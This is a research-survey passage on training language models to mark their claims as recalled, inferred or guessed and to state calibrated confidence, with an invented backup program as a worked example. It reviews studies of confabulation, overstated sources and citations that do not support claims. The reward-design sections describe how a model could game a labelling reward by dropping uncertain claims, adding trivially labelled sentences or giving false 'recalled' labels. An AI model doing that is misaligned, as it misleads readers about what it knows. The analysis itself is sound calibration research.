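For each product, one copy of the model has been trained on documents about it and the other has not. If only the trained copy states a documented mechanism, and does so consistently, it has recalled the mechanism. If both copies state it, the trained copy may have recalled or inferred it, so these claims need to be counted separately. Claims about mechanisms missing from the documents are inferences or guesses, and some of them concern products whose names the model has learned. Because the coin toss makes typical mechanisms wrong about half the time, a model cannot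 do well merely by labeling true claims "recalled".

The table shows how the results might look for one copy, with invented numbers and 100 claims in each row.

| Actual origin | Labelled "recalled" | Labelled "inferred" | Labelled "guessed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled: unusual mechanism in the documents | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Inferred: typical mechanism not in the documents | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Guessed: arbitrary detail not in the documents | 10 | 30 | 60 |

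The labels are right for 185 of the 300 claims, or 62%, but this figure doesn't show the most important error. In the middle row, the model labels 45 of its 100 inferences as memories of the product. These are confabulated mechanisms with a false source, and the label gives readers more reason to believe them than no label would.

Of the 135 claims labeled "recalled", 80 (59%) are labeled correctly. That share depends on the mix of claims as well as on the model. An explanation of an obscure product might contain four inferences for every recalled claim and no guesses. With the same error rates, only 31% of its "recalled" labels would be correct. A label that works acceptably for well-known products could therefore be wrong most of the time for obscure ones, which readers can find the least about elsewhere.

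The confidence figures allow a stricter comparison. Suppose the model gives 90% confidence to every claim in the top two rows. If "recalled" only meant "very confident", the label would be equally common in both rows. Here it appears on 80% of the recalled claims and 45% of the inferred ones. This difference of 35 percentage points gives information about origin that the confidence figure does not contain. If the difference were zero, the model might still be well calibrated, but its source labels would add no information about origin.

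## Training models to label their claims

Developers already ask their models for part of what such labels would provide. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, listed "Express uncertainty" as a default behaviour in 2024 (list reproduced in Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). OpenAI introduced the current version, organized around five values, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of these values, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the two versions similar in substance and contrasts their rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes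 character and virtue.

A model needs confidence labels to be truthful about its uncertainty. It arguably needs source labels too, because an answer that presents common industry practice as a fact about Larkvault, the invented backup program, misstates what the model knows. But a written norm only sets a target, and developers have to train the behaviour to get closer to it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's own statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

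### Learning labels from examples

The simplest method is supervised training, in which researchers collect answers that already contain labels and train a model to predict both the text and the labels. *LOVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) among many studies that taught models to state confidence in short answers. Explanations are harder because one answer can contain claims of very different reliability.

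*It's All Training* (2026) builds uncertainty marks into a model's training from the start. Its training text, called SYNTH, is entirely synthetic:

1. The researchers took 58,698 Wikipedia articles, along with some practical guides and other documents, and divided them into passages.
2. They trained two helper models on examples from a leading model. One helper writes questions about a passage. The other writes an answer, preceded by a reasoning trace, which is a record of intermediate steps.
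3. They ran the helpers about a hundred times on each passage, which produced almost 80 billion tokens.
4. They trained new models on this text alone, with no later stage of supervised or reinforcement learning.

The traces use a shorthand that includes one symbol for "certain" and another for "uncertain". A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Without these, every question in the training text would have a confident answer, and the model would learn to always give one.

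To test whether the symbols carried information, the researchers asked each model what it knew about 500 of the Wikipedia subjects. They split the answers into single facts, checked each one against the articles, and sorted the answers by which symbol was more common in the trace. The table gives the share of facts that the articles supported.

| Model size (parameters) | Traces mostly "certain" | Traces mostly "uncertain" |
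|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 350 million | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 600 million | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 13 billion, of which 1 billion are active per token | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The symbols predicted accuracy in every model except the smallest, though the accuracy gap did not grow steadily with size. The unsupported facts are not all false. For the largest model, the articles contradicted only about 10% of the facts and neither confirmed nor contradicted about 44%.

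These results concern whole answers. A trace with many "uncertain" symbols may show only that the subject is obscure. The test did not examine whether a particular claim is more likely to be false when it has one of these symbols beside it, which readers need to know when an explanation mixes sound and invented claims.

Another limitation is that the helper model writes the trace with access to the relevant passage, so its choice of symbols cannot depend on what the new model will later recall. The larger models still learned to use the symbols in ways that partly match their own knowledge. On 600 Wikipedia subjects missing from the training text, the largest model declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects in the text. When it did answer, its precision (the share of facts the articles supported, ignoring undecided ones) was 62%, compared with 82% for subjects in the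 text.

### A reward for the true probability

Supervised training gives the model a label to copy. Reinforcement learning can instead reward a label according to how well it fits the facts. The Brier score suits this purpose because, as noted earlier, a model gains nothing on average by misstating its confidence. Writing out the expected reward shows why. Suppose a claim has a chance *q* of being true, the model states confidence *p*, and the reward is −(*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The expected reward is then:

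> −[*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²]
>
> = −[*q* − 2*pq* + *p*²]
>
> = −[(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)]

The stated confidence, *p*, appears only in the first square, which is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. The remaining term, *q*(1 − *q*), comes from not knowing whether the claim is true, and no choice of label reduces it.

A linear reward, −|*p* − *y*|, has the same aim but can encourage overconfidence. Its expected value is −[*q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*)], which rises with *p* when *q* is above one half, so the best policy is to claim complete certainty. A logarithmic reward is ln *p* for a true claim and ln(1 − *p*) for a false one. The slope of its expected value is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only at *p* = *q*, so, like the Brier score, it is highest on average when the model states the true chance.

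The table shows the expected rewards for a claim with a 60% chance of being true, such as the claim that Larkvault compares hashes of file blocks.

| Stated confidence | Brier-type | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.24 | −0.48 | −0.67 |
| 0.9 | −0.33 | −0.42 | −0.98 |
| 1.0 | −0.40 | −0.40 | minus infinity |

The linear reward is highest when the model claims certainty, and the other two are highest when it claims 0.6. The logarithmic reward penalizes confident errors most, and a program has to cap it to avoid infinite penalties.

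### A score for every sentence

Zhang and colleagues used a logarithmic reward in LoVeC, a method that trains a model to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. They applied it to Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with questions about 7,919 subjects that people had raised in conversations with chatbots. Four fifths of these served for training. The main version works as follows:

1. A short supervised stage teaches the model the format.
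2. The model writes several answers to the same question, with a score after each sentence.
3. A checker compares each sentence with web pages about the subject and grades its factuality from 0 to 10. The checker is a frozen copy of the model itself, because using GPT-4o at this stage would have cost too much.
4. The reward is higher the better the confidence scores match the checker's grades. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

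The published code also raises the reward to the power of 1.5 to sharpen the contrast between good and bad scores. This technically breaks the guarantee that the true chance is the best answer. If the checker's verdicts are either true or false, the best score for a claim with an 80% chance of being true becomes about 82%, which makes no practical difference on a scale with eleven steps.

A second version learns from pairs of answers that contain the same sentences but different scores. One answer uses the checker's grades as its scores, the other has random wrong scores, and the model learns to prefer the first.

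In the results below, each method scored a fixed set of answers written by the original Llama model. GPT-4o graded the factuality of these answers, and its grades correlated at 0.88 with those of two human annotators on a sample of 312 sentences. The rank correlation measures how well a method's scores rank sentences by factuality.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | Rank correlation | Brier score on biographies |
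|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.209 |
| Comparing repeated answers | 0.145 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.200 |
| Supervised training only | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.166 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.085 |
| Learning from pairs | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.090 |

The original model had a fairly low calibration error on the main test, but its scores hardly separated true sentences from false ones. Supervised training mostly fixed this problem, and the reward-based method also fixed the calibration. The improvement carried over to biographies, which were not in the training data.

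In one example that resembles a confabulated mechanism, the model was asked about MiniGPT4 and described it as a lightweight variant of GPT-4 for settings with limited computing resources. The name suggests this, but it is false. After reinforcement learning, the model's most likely score for the sentence was 2, followed by 3 and 4. After supervised training alone, its most likely scores were 0 and then 10, as if it had learned which scores are common but not that they form a scale.

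LoVeC hardly discourages false sentences. A small bonus rewards factuality, but most of the reward depends on how accurate the confidence score is, so an invented mechanism marked 1 out of 10 counts as a success. That is reasonable if readers or software act on the scores. Giving each sentence a single score is a more serious problem for explanations. The second sentence about Larkvault combines a false claim, that the program compares hashes of file blocks, with a true one, that it encrypts everything before upload. A middling score for the sentence would be accurate but would not show which claim to doubt.

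The test questions asked for a paragraph about a person, place, company or other subject. Such paragraphs are more like explanations than single-fact answers are, but applying the results to explanations of mechanisms is still an extrapolation.

### Matching confidence to consistency

A model can also learn to report how consistent its answers are. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling several answers and measuring how far they agree. The paper calls a stated confidence faithful if it matches this estimate, whether or not the sentence is true. The method addresses the gap that Liang and colleagues measured with the Bullshit Index, between a model's internal estimate and its statements.

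Training used 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions. The main reward is for faithfulness, and smaller rewards cover accuracy, agreement between confidence and truth, and format. The new element is that the model must also predict how faithful its scores are. If *F* is the share of sentences whose confidence is close to the internal estimate, and *F′* is the model's prediction of that share, the quality of its self-assessment is:

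> *Z* = 1 − (*F′* − *F*)²

When an answer is more faithful than the average of its group, training multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + *Z*. Suppose 80% of the sentences in an answer have faithful scores. The multiplier is 1.99 if the model predicted 90% and 1.51 if it predicted 10%. Among answers with above-average faithfulness, training therefore favours those whose faithfulness the model predicted accurately.

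The table shows the average faithfulness over ten sets of questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Before training | Without the self-assessment step | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

Both models kept or improved their accuracy. A separate program can then turn the numbers into hedges suited to the reader, and faithfulness after this step is 0.82 and 0.83. On the same measure, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with prompts designed to draw out their uncertainty.

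However, consistency is a doubtful target for confabulated mechanisms, for the same reason that repeated sampling does poorly at separating recall from inference. If a model states in 17 of 20 answers that Larkvault compares hashes, a faithful confidence is about 85%, even though the claim is false. This kind of training should therefore help more with guesses than with inferences from what is typical. The smaller rewards for accuracy and factual calibration discourage this error but do not eliminate it.

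### From confidence labels to source labels

SYNTH's symbols, LoVeC's scores and the metacognitive method all concern confidence. None of them trains a model to distinguish a claim it recalled about a product from one it inferred from similar products. SYNTH comes closest, because some of its examples include up to ten passages and an answer that cites them. These examples in effect teach a model to label claims it read in a document, but not to distinguish recalled claims from inferred ones.

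Rewarding a model for accurate confidence does not train it to distinguish claims it recalls from claims it infers. If the claim that Larkvault encrypts files has a 95% chance of being true, the best confidence label is 0.95 whether the claim comes from a review that mentioned encryption or from an inference based on industry practice. Training a model to label sources requires a reward that depends on each claim's origin, and therefore training data in which that origin is known.

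The following plan, which is a proposal, adapts the test with invented products described earlier.

1. Prepare the products and documents as in that test. Train one copy of a model on many rewordings of the documents and keep another copy untrained.
2. Ask both copies to explain each product 20 times, and split the answers into claims.
3. Compare the two copies' answers to find each claim's origin, as in that test, and label the claim accordingly. A detail that changes from one answer to the next counts as "guessed". Set aside typical mechanisms that the documents mention, because their origin remains unclear.
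4. Attach these labels to the trained copy's own answers and use them for a short supervised stage.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning that rewards correct labels.
6. Test the model on kinds of product that were absent from the labelled answers, such as dishwashers if it practised on software.

*It's All Training* offers some evidence that technical documents can be used in the first step. The researchers generated rewordings, questions and answers from telecommunications standards and Wikipedia articles, then trained their 600-million-parameter model further on them. Afterward, the documents supported 38.8% of the model's factual claims about the standards, up from 21.5%. Before this training, the model tended to invent plausible but wrong expansions of technical acronyms.

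The reward in the fifth step can reflect the fact that a false "recalled" is the most misleading label. Suppose a correct label earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and a false "recalled" costs *k* points. If *r* is the chance that the model recalled the claim and the only alternative is "inferred", the expected rewards are:

> "recalled": *r* − *k*(1 − *r*)
>
> "inferred": 1 − *r*

"Recalled" is the better choice only if *r* exceeds (1 + *k*)/(2 + *k*). This threshold is one half with no extra penalty (*k* = 0) and three quarters with an extra penalty of 2 points (*k* = 2).

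### Learning the style of labelling

One objection is that the model would learn only what labelled answers look like, not where its claims come from. In the planned data, exact figures would usually be labelled "guessed", common mechanisms "inferred" and odd ones "recalled". A model could score well by learning those three associations. When asked about a real product, it would then label an odd mechanism "recalled" even if it had made it up.

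A model can learn to use confidence labels that don't track its accuracy. SYNTH's smallest model made slightly fewer claims when it used the "uncertain" symbol, but those claims were no less accurate than usual. The supervised version of LoVeC ranked the confidence scores 0 and 10 next to each other for a sentence about MiniGPT4. Cheang and colleagues' refusal training taught models to recognize missing knowledge but not misleading associations, which are probably closer to confabulated mechanisms.

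Three checks would show whether the planned training had avoided this.

- A second model that has never seen the documents labels the same claims from their wording alone. If it is right 75% of the time and the trained model 78%, only three percentage points can come from anything beyond wording.
- The trained model labels one sentence about two products. "It compares hashes of file blocks" goes with the name of a product whose documents mention hashes, then with one whose documents are silent. This is a use for the typical mechanisms set aside in the third step. The label should change although the sentence does not.
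- Researchers train two copies in the same way to write labels, but on documents about different products, and give both the same explanation. Each should use "recalled" mainly for the products in its own documents.

The model may well fail the second check. The experiments suggest that a model's internal state can be much the same whether it has a strong association with backup programs in general or a memory of one program. If the two states are identical, no reward can teach the model to separate them, and it will rely on wording instead. If they differ slightly, training might teach the model to use a signal that it currently does not use. The Polish models similarly failed to use a clear signal of whether a name was familiar.

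A model that learned to label claims from their wording could still give sensible warnings, such as marking every unsupported-looking file size "guessed", even if it had no access to its own memory. But marking a claim "recalled" because it sounds unusual would give readers a false reason to trust it. If a model fails these checks, a developer could keep its "guessed" labels and drop the "recalled" ones.

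### Teaching facts the model does not know

Training a model to label its claims can increase confabulation, for example when the supervised answers contain facts the model has never learned. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied this with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the facts about 2,000 of these people through rewritten biographies. They then trained it to answer questions. One version of this training used known facts. The other versions replaced all the facts of one type with facts about people the model had never encountered.

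The replacement cut accuracy on known facts of the same type by more than half. For instance, if all the training questions about universities concerned unfamiliar people, the model became much worse at naming the universities of people it knew. Accuracy also fell on other types of fact and on real questions drawn from Wikidata. Even a small number of unfamiliar facts lowered accuracy if the training data contained no familiar ones of the same type.

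Dang and colleagues trace part of the effect to attention. After training on unfamiliar facts, the model drew less information from the person's name and more from the surrounding words. Adding a penalty that kept the attention layers' output close to its original state considerably reduced the damage on facts of the same type, which suggests that the change in attention is a cause of the damage. The effect spread to other tasks mainly through shared wording, and similarity of meaning made little difference. Accuracy fell by about 17–19% on tasks worded like the ones with unfamiliar facts and by about 6–7% on tasks worded differently.

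When explaining a product, a model that attended less to the name would rely more on the kind of product, which is probably how confabulated mechanisms arise. If every training question had the form "How does the backup program X work?", the damage could spread to real questions with the same wording. This extrapolates from the experiment, which tested only biographical facts and reasoning about them.

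Dang and colleagues' remedy, KnownPatch, leaves some familiar facts until the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy approached that of a model trained only on familiar facts, and even 5% helped. Mixing them throughout the data worked less well. The planned source-label training can also avoid much of the problem by attaching labels to what the model already writes, instead of giving it reference answers to copy. The model does learn new facts from the training documents, but in a separate stage before it practises answering, as with the biographies.

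### Rewarding false claims by accident

Training a model on its own answers also has a drawback. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) examined reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer without checking the reasoning. A model may state that Everest is in Arizona before correctly answering "Mount Everest". The reward then reinforces the whole text, including the false location.

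Researchers trained six open models on two sets of 3,609 questions. They extracted false statements from rewarded responses, made each one an option in a multiple-choice question, and tested how often the model chose it before and after the update. For comparison, they did the same with false statements the models had produced on questions outside the training set.

| False statements | Change in how often the model chose them |
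|---|---|
| From rewarded responses | +4.83 percentage points |
| From questions outside training | +0.17 points |

In the experiment with general-knowledge questions, retracting false statements gave almost no protection, as the model came to remember them about as well as the others. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, where a rare correct response earns a large reward relative to the rest. After the update, the models chose "None of the above" 7.23 points less often when it was an option. The multiple-choice test does not measure how often the models would make the false statements unprompted, although they also became more likely to generate them.

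Rewarding labels could also make a model memorize its errors. If a model writes that Larkvault's blocks are 4 MB and correctly marks the claim "guessed", or scores it 1 out of 10, a reward for the whole sentence makes the model more likely to repeat the 4 MB claim as well as the label. Retractions did not prevent memorization, so a cautious label may not either. LoVeC's average factuality did not fall, but it was measured on new subjects, so it would not show whether the model had memorized particular errors from training.

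One possible response is to check the reasoning as well as the answer, but Atmakuru and Goyal point out two difficulties. Checking every statement in a long trace takes a lot of work, and penalizing every false one might suppress the habit of trying an idea and rejecting it, which helps with mathematics. They also tried a common penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, but it reduced the effect by only about half a point.

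Labels allow a more direct remedy, since a developer can apply the training signal only to the label and not to the claim. LoVeC comes close to this when it trains on pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair contain the same sentences, so the preference between them mostly concerns the scores. Its initial supervised stage still trains the model on its own false sentences, but a developer could exclude those sentences from the training signal there too. Whether this prevents memorization is untested.

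### Saying less and hedging more

A reward for good labels can also change which claims a model makes. The Brier derivation assumes a fixed claim, but a model that writes its own answer also selects the claims in it. Even with perfect labels, a claim with chance *q* of being true incurs an average penalty of *q*(1 − *q*). Three claims with chances of 95%, 60% and 10% incur penalties of 0.048, 0.24 and 0.09, an average of about 0.13. Without the 60% claim, the average falls to about 0.07. A model that maximized this reward would drop the claims with chances closest to 50%, including many inferences that readers would find useful. It could also add absurd sentences and label them certainly false without penalty.

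SYNTH's models made fewer claims when their traces were uncertain, about 15–20% fewer in all but the smallest model. That may be desirable if the missing claims were mostly false. Atmakuru and Goyal also cite research in which rewarding outcomes made long-form answers shorter or less detailed. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the results depended heavily on the choice of training questions. With randomly chosen questions, Qwen3 8B's faithfulness rose from 0.54 to 0.76, but its accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.23. With questions chosen partly because the model rated its own performance on them very high or very low, faithfulness reached 0.83 and accuracy 0.57.

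Zhang and colleagues looked for this kind of side effect and found little sign of it. After reinforcement training, their Llama model's average answer length fell from 134 words to 131, and its factuality score rose from 0.72 to 0.73. The small bonus for true sentences may have helped. A stronger safeguard would reward coverage directly by counting how many of the known facts about a subject an answer includes, which is how Giordano and Razniewski measure recall.

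A Brier-type reward already discourages a model from hedging every claim. Labelling every claim 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.25 per claim, far more than the average penalty for giving 0.95 to claims that are 95% likely to be true. But a reward that only counts correct source labels doesn't discourage a model from giving every claim the same label. If 80% of the claims in the training data are inferences, a model that marks everything "inferred" is right 80% of the time, and an extra penalty for a false "recalled" strengthens the incentive to do so. Developers could balance the data so that each origin is equally common, or give rarer origins more weight. They would also have to track how often the model marks real memories "recalled", because the penalty might eliminate false uses of that label by making the model stop using it altogether.

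## What documents and web search change

A model with a product's documentation in its input can take its claims from that text instead of relying on memory of their source. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a manual or the web for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. Documentation improved the answers in the earlier tests on Python libraries and power networks, and readers can also check answers against it.

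Without documents, a reader cannot observe whether a model recalled a claim or inferred it, because the evidence is in the model's weights. A reader who has a document can instead check whether a passage supports the claim by comparing the two. Suppose the manual for Larkvault, the invented backup program, says that it keeps old versions, copies changed files, and finds changes by checking each file's size and modification date. The manual would support the first two claims in the worked example and contradict the confabulated one, that Larkvault finds changes by comparing hashes.

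The manual doesn't mention encryption, blocks or the format of the index. A label such as "not in the manual" would therefore group the claim about encryption, which is very likely true, with the guesses about 4 MB blocks and a SQLite file. The reader still needs to know how the model arrived at each of these claims and how likely it is to be true.

### When the material covers part of a question

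Models often fill such gaps without mentioning it. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this with three-part questions, giving the model reference material on one, two or all three parts. The test used five scenarios about UK immigration, international education and software tools, each with six versions of the material. The resulting 30 cases had 50 covered and 40 uncovered parts in total.

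Most of the partial versions make it easy to draw a conclusion they don't support. In one scenario, the user asks whether visa holders must pay the UK's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the family is covered. One version of the material explains that visa holders must pay and that dependants have the same entitlement as the main visa holder, but not what the payment covers. The material therefore doesn't establish that healthcare is free for the whole family, though a reader could easily assume so.

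Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each case five times. The default prompt only called the material "your reference material". In a second condition, Mohammadi added a sentence telling the model to answer only from the material and to point out any part of the question that the material didn't cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged each part of each answer. Mohammadi later repeated the grading with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

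| | Haiku, default | Haiku, instructed | Llama, default | Llama, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| The same, stronger judge | 85% | 2% | 93% | 9% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported addition | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| The same, stronger judge | 56% | 17% | 41% | 19% |

The default figures show how these models behave without instructions on how to use the material. The models can mostly avoid unsupported claims about parts the material does not cover, since a one-sentence instruction almost eliminated them. The instruction had a small drawback for Llama, which failed to answer 7% of the parts that the material did cover. Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect without documents when their instructions allowed "I don't know".

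Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* reports a comparable test of 16 models, most of them newer. The company, which runs a marketplace for AI agents, asked models to extract details from web pages that lacked them but contained something similar, such as an old price instead of the current one. Telling the models to leave missing fields empty and not to guess cut invented values from 70.7% to 20.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol's invented values fell from 30 to 6 across 36 pages. The test ran each model only once, but the results suggest that an instruction is less effective when the page contains a plausible substitute. Mohammadi cites a related finding by Setiawan that telling small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading.

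### Making the text stronger than it is

With the instruction, Mohammadi's models rarely added new facts, and most of their remaining errors overstated what the material supported. One model answered a user's question about bots with a flat "No", although the material was only that "many job sites prohibit bots". Another answer gave 6.5 as the required test score, when it was the requirement for most degree programmes. A third told the user that they needed explicit consent, although the material listed consent as one possible legal basis and a contract as another.

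The same thing could easily happen with a product. If Larkvault's manual stated that the program encrypts most backups before upload, a model might cite the manual for the claim that it encrypts all of them. A reader who followed the citation would find a passage with nearly the same wording and might not notice that the model had dropped "most".

These overstatements are also hard to grade. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts from the instructed answers without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with Haiku on 20 and with Sonnet on 22. In most disagreements, Mohammadi saw an added claim in a covered part and the judge did not. On rereading, Mohammadi decided some of these were real overstatements that Haiku had missed and others were only close paraphrases.

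The comparison between the two models also depended on the judge. By default, Haiku as judge rated 54% of its own parts as handled correctly, compared with 44% of Llama's. Sonnet rated the same answers at 30% and 32%, a difference well within chance. Haiku may have favoured its own answers, but it was also more lenient than Sonnet towards both models. The instruction had a large effect under either judge.

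Mohammadi also scored 20 answers with RAGAS faithfulness, a standard measure of whether an answer stays within its source. None received a perfect score, not even the five that Mohammadi had found free of unsupported claims, partly because the measure counted statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Training a model on this measure would discourage it from admitting that it lacks information.

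Mohammadi presents the study as a pilot. One person wrote all the cases and grading rules and did all the hand labelling. The study covered only two fairly small models, and both judges come from Anthropic. Only one of the five scenarios involved software. The default rates could be quite different for other models or questions.

### A manual for a television

Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, tested models' answers to questions about a Samsung smart television. A retrieval system supplied passages from the user manual. Three linguistics students judged 100 answers from each model, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained information that was not in the manual. Annotators had written half of the questions for an earlier dataset about the manual, and the other half came from community forums such as Amazon's product questions.

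GPT-4o hallucinated in 9 of its answers and the much smaller Llama-3-8B in 13. Lewis and colleagues then trained Llama on 416 questions and answers that Llama had written from the manual and GPT-4o had corrected. This reduced the number of Llama's answers with hallucinations to 7.

For the last version, they added 100 examples in which the model received the wrong passage. The desired response acknowledged the question and the gap, for instance by apologizing that the section contained nothing about selecting Dynamic mode. After this training, the model hallucinated in 6 answers. The students rated 91 of its answers as good, compared with 75 for the original Llama. The good answers include correct statements that the passage did not contain the answer, which rose from 24 to 31. The model never claimed that information was missing when it was there.

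With only 100 questions, the fall from 13 hallucinations to 6 could be partly chance, but the increase in good answers was statistically significant. The models are old, and newer ones may not need this training. Fewer than half of the forum questions had answers in the manual, so a system that used only the manual would have to decline most of what these owners wanted to know. This mix of questions is more likely to hold for other products than the training results are.

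### A real source that does not support the claim

Web search gives a model far more material than one manual, but the model still has to find the right page and report accurately what it says. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model read the first answer and asked a follow-up question, then did the same with the second, so each conversation had three answers.

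On the first three subjects, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A judge model retrieved the full text of the sources and checked whether each one existed as described and supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, for the claim that the set covers "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, SimpleQA's answers should not change over time. Checking only that the paper existed would not have caught the error.

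Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checked them for invented packages, imports, functions and arguments, and counted a whole answer as a hallucination if it contained any of these. The table shows the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search.

| Failure rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
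| Average over the four subjects | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Research: source missing or misdescribed | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Research: source does not support the claim | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |

In these figures, a true claim with the wrong source also counts as a failure, so they are not rates of false statements. Without search, a model had to recall sources as well as facts, so some of the improvement from search is in the citations rather than the facts. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The judge's decisions about content matched those of two human annotators 88% of the time, on a sample of about 120 claims.

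Search helped models cite real sources much more than it helped them cite sources that supported their claims. With search, GPT-5.2 cited a missing or misdescribed source for only 6.4% of its research claims, but the cited source did not support the content of about half of the claims. One reason is that the models could not open PDFs from the search results, while the judge could. Another, Fan and colleagues suggest, is that paper titles and function names appear all over the web, but the details are often only in the full text. In programming, too, the models invented functions and arguments more often than packages.

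Products are probably similar in this respect. Shops and reviews repeat a product's name many times, while an explanation of how it works may appear only in a service manual. A search for how Larkvault finds changed files might return the two reviews and several good articles about other backup programs. The model could then cite one of those articles for the same confabulated claim that Larkvault compares hashes. The article would be real and accurate, but it would not mention Larkvault.

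Fan and colleagues also tested when models guess. They asked short questions about invented artworks and research papers, and questions with the same wording about real but obscure ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and to give wrong answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item has left a few traces in the training text, so a guess has some chance of being right.

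Larkvault has two reviews and one forum thread, so it would be obscure in this sense. If the finding extends to products, a test that uses invented products may underestimate how often models make up details about real but obscure ones.

### Training a model without names

Even when a source supports a claim, the model may have written the claim from memory and found the source afterwards. A study by Wallat and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in up to 57% of citations in the systems it examined. Knowing that a manual supports a claim is usually enough for a reader who only wants to know whether to believe it, but a developer who wants to know whether the model will follow the manual when it contradicts the model's memory also needs to know whether the model took the claim from the manual.

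One way to make the two match is to leave the model with little to remember. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced names in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184 before pretraining. They trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, one on the original text and one on the masked text. The models trained on masked text also receive questions and documents with placeholders, and a program restores the names in the answer.

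The table compares one such pair, with 1.7 billion parameters. Natural Questions is a set of questions that people typed into Google, and LAMA tests recall of simple facts.

| | Ordinary model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on LAMA, no documents | 27.3% | 2.1% |
| Score on Natural Questions with retrieved passages | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| Used the search tool when it had the choice (Natural Questions) | 41% | 56% |
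| Unsupported answers with the search tool (Natural Questions) | 21.5% | 13.2% |

The masked model retained almost no information about named people and places, made better use of the passages, and searched more often. But even with the search tool, 9–13% of its answers across three sets of questions lacked support. The masking missed 10–13% of names, so the model retained some information about them, but the LAMA result suggests very little. Most of the unsupported answers were probably guesses or inferences.

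This training might remove the wrong knowledge for preventing confabulated mechanisms. It would remove the product's name from a sentence such as "Larkvault keeps old versions", so the model would learn only that some program keeps old versions. The model would still learn from hundreds of similar sentences that backup programs compare hashes and encrypt files. It would then be unable to recall facts about Larkvault but could still confabulate a mechanism from this general knowledge. This is a prediction, because Cohen and colleagues did not test explanations of products.

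The approach would still simplify labelling, because no one would have to work out whether the model had recalled a claim. If a model has no memory of particular products, a specific claim either comes from a document or has no specific basis. However, the model cannot help with well-known products unless someone supplies the documents. The models were also small, and the researchers trained them further for each test, so it is unclear how well this would work in a large general assistant.

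### Attaching evidence to each claim

A system can also keep a record of the evidence behind each claim. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes a format for these records. Each record links a claim to a passage and to the version of the document the passage came from, and it keeps supporting evidence separate from contradicting evidence. If the system could not measure something, such as how well the evidence supports the claim, the record must include the reason it wasn't measured instead of a default score.

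Both researchers belong to the organization that develops the system they tested, and nobody else has replicated their results. Several results are unfavourable to the system and show where evidence labels can fail.

One method of checking whether a passage supports a claim scored the overlap in wording between the two. On a set of constructed examples, claims that the evidence contradicted scored higher on average (0.89) than claims it supported (0.78). Changing a number, a date or a "not" can reverse a statement while leaving nearly all its words in place.

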